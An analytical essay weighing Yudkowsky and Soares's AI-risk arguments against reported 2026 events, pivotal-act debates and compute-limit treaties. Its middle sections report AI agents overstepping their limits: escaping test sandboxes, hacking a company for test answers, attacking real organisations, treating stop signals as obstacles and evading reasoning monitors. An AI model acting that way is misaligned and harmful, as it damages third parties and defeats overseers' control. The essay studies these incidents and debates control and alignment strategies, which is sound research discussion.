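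This counts against the view that an AI able to settle the hardest questions in mathematics would already be acting on large aims of its own. It also fits poorly with Soares's 2023 explanation that models seemed to want so little because they were weak at long tasks. Here, thousands of agents worked on a long task for 88 hours, and the target they pursued was the one OpenAI gave them.

It counts less against Yudkowsky, because he had ranked proving theorems as the safest kind of task. He and Soares also present the details of the Sable story as illustrations. They firmly predict only the ending, in which people lose to a superintelligence, much as a person can expect to lose to the chess program Stockfish without knowing its moves in advance.

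Another difficulty with using the proofs as evidence of safety is that good results can't rule out an AI like Sable. Galvanic's engineers also saw only good results the next morning. But if good work can never count in an AI's favour, people who suspect it of hidden aims need other evidence, perhaps from studying its internal workings.

The proofs also don't show that a narrow prover without goals would have been enough, because OpenAI used general models and ran them as agents. A system trained only on formal proofs might have found the same results. People still chose the problems. *The Month AI Conquered Math*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that after some earlier results, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company's model Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. Brown added that Astra had failed on other major problems, though that soon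 changed.

The Sable story includes something close to a narrow tool. Sable makes a version of itself that is smarter at biomedicine but has to follow orders, and uses it to design a deadly virus. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently think such a system could exist. In the story, Sable knows how to make one and the human engineers don't, and the system's obedience doesn't protect anyone because it takes its orders from Sable.

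### The security tests of 2026

An AI has many more opportunities to break rules when it is tested on hacking than when it writes a mathematical proof. Several such tests went wrong in 2026.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to the test. Soares discussed the case in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *OpenAI models hacked into another AI company by themselves* (2026). He said nobody had told the models to cheat, but they "didn't care". He thought making AIs smarter without knowing how to make them care would end badly.

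The blogger Scott Alexander took a similar view in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Early language models learned mainly to predict text, so their training did little to give them goals. Companies then trained them to succeed at coding, hacking and games, and Alexander argued that this taught them to pursue success in ways their makers didn't intend. He acknowledged that a hacking test naturally prompts a model to hack, that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, and that it might have set up the environment badly.

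Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blamed the company. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she said very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. She thought talk of autonomy or intent excused OpenAI while making its models look powerful. Scientific American quoted another comment that the agent had "not gone rogue", since it had done what it was asked.

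These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Alexander points out that the imaginary paperclip maximiser was also doing what it was told. OpenAI's models wanted, in the behavioural sense, to finish their task, even if they had no private plan. Khlaaf can still be right that better isolation would have stopped them.

The Claude cases are better documented. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which its models entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because someone had set up the tests wrongly. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe. It believes that none of the four would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

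People who think safety depends on access can therefore cite these incidents. So can people who think it depends on capability, because a much weaker model with the same accidental connection would probably have achieved nothing.

Anthropic found that the models were reckless, meaning they kept trying to finish the task even when this could do harm, and that they tended to read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. To study this, its researchers restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system.

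Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but it continued in most reruns.

In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A mistaken connection can't explain those runs, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

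The evidence on Christiano's objection is mixed. In the four cases it studied, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, and some of the models tried to stop the task. This fits Christiano's picture of an AI that takes its target from the prompt, and gives little support to Soares's claim that AIs will end up with quite different targets. But setting the target didn't give people control over what the models would do to reach it. Mythos 5 treated signs that it should stop as something to get around, much as Soares would expect.

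The incidents also weaken the hope that people can keep agents safe by reading their reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

Anthropic also looked for the cause in its training. It found biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, which rewards success, but the rate didn't rise as training went on, and adding more exercises meant to teach good behaviour lowered it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Developers can apparently shape an AI's temperament to some extent, which Yudkowsky and Soares tend to play down. But 30% is still a lot,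 and the improvement may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

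## Why not build only AI that is too weak to be dangerous?

If training can give a capable AI goals that nobody chose, developers could stop at AI that is too weak to do much harm. Yudkowsky explains why he thinks this would fail in several items of *AGI Ruin*, which he calls a "poorly organized list of individual rants". Put in order, they make roughly this argument:

1. Once an AI is capable enough, a mistake about its aims kills everyone, so its makers get no second try.
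2. About two years after one developer can build such an AI, several others will be able to as well. Sooner or later one of them will do it badly.
3. Only a pivotal act, a single action large enough to stop all the others, will prevent this.
4. People don't know how to perform such an act by themselves, or they could do it today. They need an AI to work out something they couldn't.
5. An AI that can do this is not passively safe. It could kill everyone, and only its design keeps it from doing so.
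6. People can't make it safe by checking its plan first, because they can't foresee all the effects of a plan they couldn't have devised.

Somebody has to run an AI that could kill everyone and get it right the first time. A developer who builds only weak AI doesn't remove the danger posed by others who build strong AI.

Whether an AI has permission to act makes little difference to the first premise. Yudkowsky's list of dangerous cases includes AIs that build molecular machinery, with or without authorisation, and AIs that can manipulate people, whether or not anyone has authorised their contact with them. They are all on the list because of how smart they are. Yudkowsky compares a safe one to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down if its operators stop maintaining the conditions that keep it stable.

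### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train and run AI. He says he doesn't advocate it. It would require tiny machines to hunt down every chip in a very complicated world, and he thinks some other act would be easier to do safely. He told Ngo in 2021 that he had one in mind, which he said was also far outside what is politically acceptable, but he didn't name it.

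Yudkowsky uses the example of shutting down every GPU in the world as a measure of power, and calls it a "mild overestimate" of what it would take to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. He also tests safety proposals by asking whether developers could use the method on a system capable of doing this. He expects either that the system will be too weak for the job or that the method won't keep such a strong system safe. For instance, having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter might improve public debate, but a rival laboratory could still destroy the world six months later.

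Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would switch to theorem-proving at once if a proof could save the world. He imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. The proofs that AI found in 2026 have no such use, because none makes it harder for anyone to build AI.

The fourth premise is a hasty inference from "people can't do this today" to "this takes dangerous intelligence". People leave many things undone because the work is slow or expensive. For example, no inspectorate has enough staff to read the activity logs of every large data centre, but a fairly weak AI might be able to. A government would still have to want the inspections, and Yudkowsky expressed doubts about that when Ngo suggested something similar.

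### Ngo's alternatives

Ngo complained that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default", because anything short of one decisive action counts as a failure, even if it makes disaster much less likely. He agreed to argue on those terms anyway, and suggested using AI to speed up alignment research, or to monitor AI projects so closely that the US and China could work together without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. AI might also help produce evidence of the danger that would scare leaders into slowing down.

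Yudkowsky thought governments would never accept monitoring strict enough to work once the know-how had spread. He also asked what the AI would add, since people could start such monitoring now if it were possible. As for evidence, he took "sufficiently compelling" arguments to mean superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to make safe.

That reply works better against arguments than against demonstrations. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused parts of its work on frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Nobody had to manipulate OpenAI into pausing. An AI far too weak to end the world gave its makers a reason to slow down, although a partial pause at one company is much less than Ngo hoped for.

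### Many small contributions

Paul Christiano rejects the third premise. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that safe AIs could reduce the danger in many ways without any single act being pivotal. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that a dangerous AI would need to grow explosively, for example by fixing security holes before such an AI can exploit them. He expects AI to manage big technological projects by learning smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combining those skills in large collaborations, which at first would include many people.

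Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky misjudges the politics, because a laboratory strong enough to take away the world's computers could dictate a new world order, and governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political influence has a better chance, although he agrees that getting everyone to refrain from building powerful AI would be very hard. The response to COVID-19 made him less confident that humanity rises to such challenges.

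Christiano acknowledges that he states most of these disagreements without arguing for them. In an invented example, if the chance of catastrophe is 20% a year, the chance of surviving 20 years is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If many small contributions cut the yearly risk to 5%, that chance rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. No single act produced this improvement, so Christiano is right that help need not be pivotal to be valuable. But the risk still adds up over time, and unless the yearly risk keeps falling, something eventually has to bring it close to zero. Yudkowsky's premise is more plausible as a claim about that last step.

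### Critch's objection to aiming at pivotal acts

The AI researcher Andrew Critch is more worried about what happens to people who plan a pivotal act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he imagines an organisation that intends to shut down every other AGI project by force, perhaps by hacking, sabotage or threats. It would have to hire people who tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and they might come to distrust each other too. Rival companies would fear for their property and even their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. If the organisation got a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could intervene.

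Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some project probably will cause it if the world lets all of them continue. But he denies that the first group to build a safe AGI must therefore attack the others. Well before building one, the group could show influential outsiders its systems' surprising abilities and ask them to help with regulation. Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to do it.

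One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who talk about pivotal acts have often just given up on persuading institutions such as the United Nations. Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course together through many separate acts. According to a commenter's paraphrase on Critch's post, Yudkowsky objected that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", would also need steps that are politically unacceptable today.

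Critch could be right about the harm even if Yudkowsky's third premise is true. The premise is about what survival requires, and a company that acted on it might still make survival less likely.

### Could AI do the alignment research?

Many developers hope that AI too weak to be dangerous could work out how to make stronger AI safe. OpenAI once had a "superalignment" team for this purpose, and Yudkowsky and Soares think Anthropic now relies on a similar idea. They argue against it in chapter 11 of their 2025 book and in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page of its supplement. Human scientists have made only a little progress in understanding intelligence in seventy years, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI able to do the rest of that work would also be smart enough to deceive people.

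They add that people couldn't tell its good solutions from its bad ones. If researchers find a flaw, they can ask for another proposal, but repeating this may only produce one so complicated that they can't see its flaws. Researchers already disagree about which alignment plans are good, even though those plans come from humans who aren't trying to trick them.

Christiano finds this much too confident, because in almost every field of research, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Mathematics is the clearest case, since a program can check a proof that no human could have found. Yudkowsky counters that someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not understand why it blows cold air. That person could test it by switching it on, as engineers do with most inventions, but nobody could safely test a superintelligence this way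 if the first failure kills everyone. Christiano answers that researchers can study the same kinds of failure in weaker systems, including attempts to deceive them, and learn a lot before failures become that dangerous.

A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (2026) thought people could probably understand an AI's design for a pivotal act in principle, but that doing so might take months or years, and they might not have that long.

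In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This supports Christiano's prediction that AI would become very useful to researchers before it became catastrophically dangerous. It is weaker evidence that alignment will keep up with capabilities, because AI research also makes models more capable, and Christiano expected progress on both to speed up. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

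### Limits on what anyone may train

If capability is the danger, rules about how companies release or use AI come too late. A company could obey them all and still have a dangerous model on its own computers. Its staff could use the model, thieves could copy it, and it might escape by itself. Governments would need to limit which models anyone trains.

MIRI spent most of its history on technical research. It began turning towards policy and public communication in mid-2023, as it explains in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), and it now wants an international halt. The book's supplement includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets limits in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs during training:

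- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, developers must report the training to an international agency beforehand. The agency can monitor it, and can pause it if the model looks worrying.
- Above 10²⁴, the treaty bans training. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³.

These limits are strict. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a later version of the proposal. The agency's council could vote by a two-thirds majority to exempt things like medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

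The treaty would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost around $500,000. Together they can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so even at full speed they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Breaking the training limit in secret would therefore be very slow for someone who stayed just under the chip limit. The supplement describes its numbers as guesses, and 16 chips is twice what the book calls clearly safe.

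Better algorithms would let people train a dangerous AI with less computation, so the treaty also restricts research into more efficient training, and the agency can lower the limits. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as a deal between the US and China that other countries could join. The agreement could delay superintelligence for decades. Members could punish violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. This would give governments the emergency powers that Critch didn't want AI companies to have.

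The treaty is in tension with Yudkowsky's earlier pessimism. In 2022, he wrote that if the powerful developers all held back, they would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. The treaty tries to stop both, relying on the fact that a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, whereas Yudkowsky had stressed that GPUs "are everywhere". MIRI acknowledges the common objection that governments lack the political will, but replies that policies often gain support suddenly, perhaps because of a crisis or a near miss. If that happens, governments could stop dangerous projects without a powerful AI to help them. The third premise would then be false, and building only weak AI would be a reasonable plan.

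### OpenAI's proposed cap

In November 2026, OpenAI also proposed limiting capability itself. *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

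OpenAI agrees with MIRI that restricting an AI's permissions isn't enough, but it would allow much more capable AI than MIRI would. It wants to keep building smarter AI and asks laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI surpasses people. MIRI's limit would have ruled out GPT-4, and governments would enforce it.

Pachocki had suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean of these probabilities is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. This is about the same uncertainty as in a choice between four equally likely words. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum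 perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

That last objection is especially serious if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so it would be an obvious way to keep improving models under the cap. It also rewards success at hard tasks, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to acquire persistent goals. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this loophole because it also counts the computation used for reinforcement learning, although two models trained with the same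 amount of computation can still have very different abilities.
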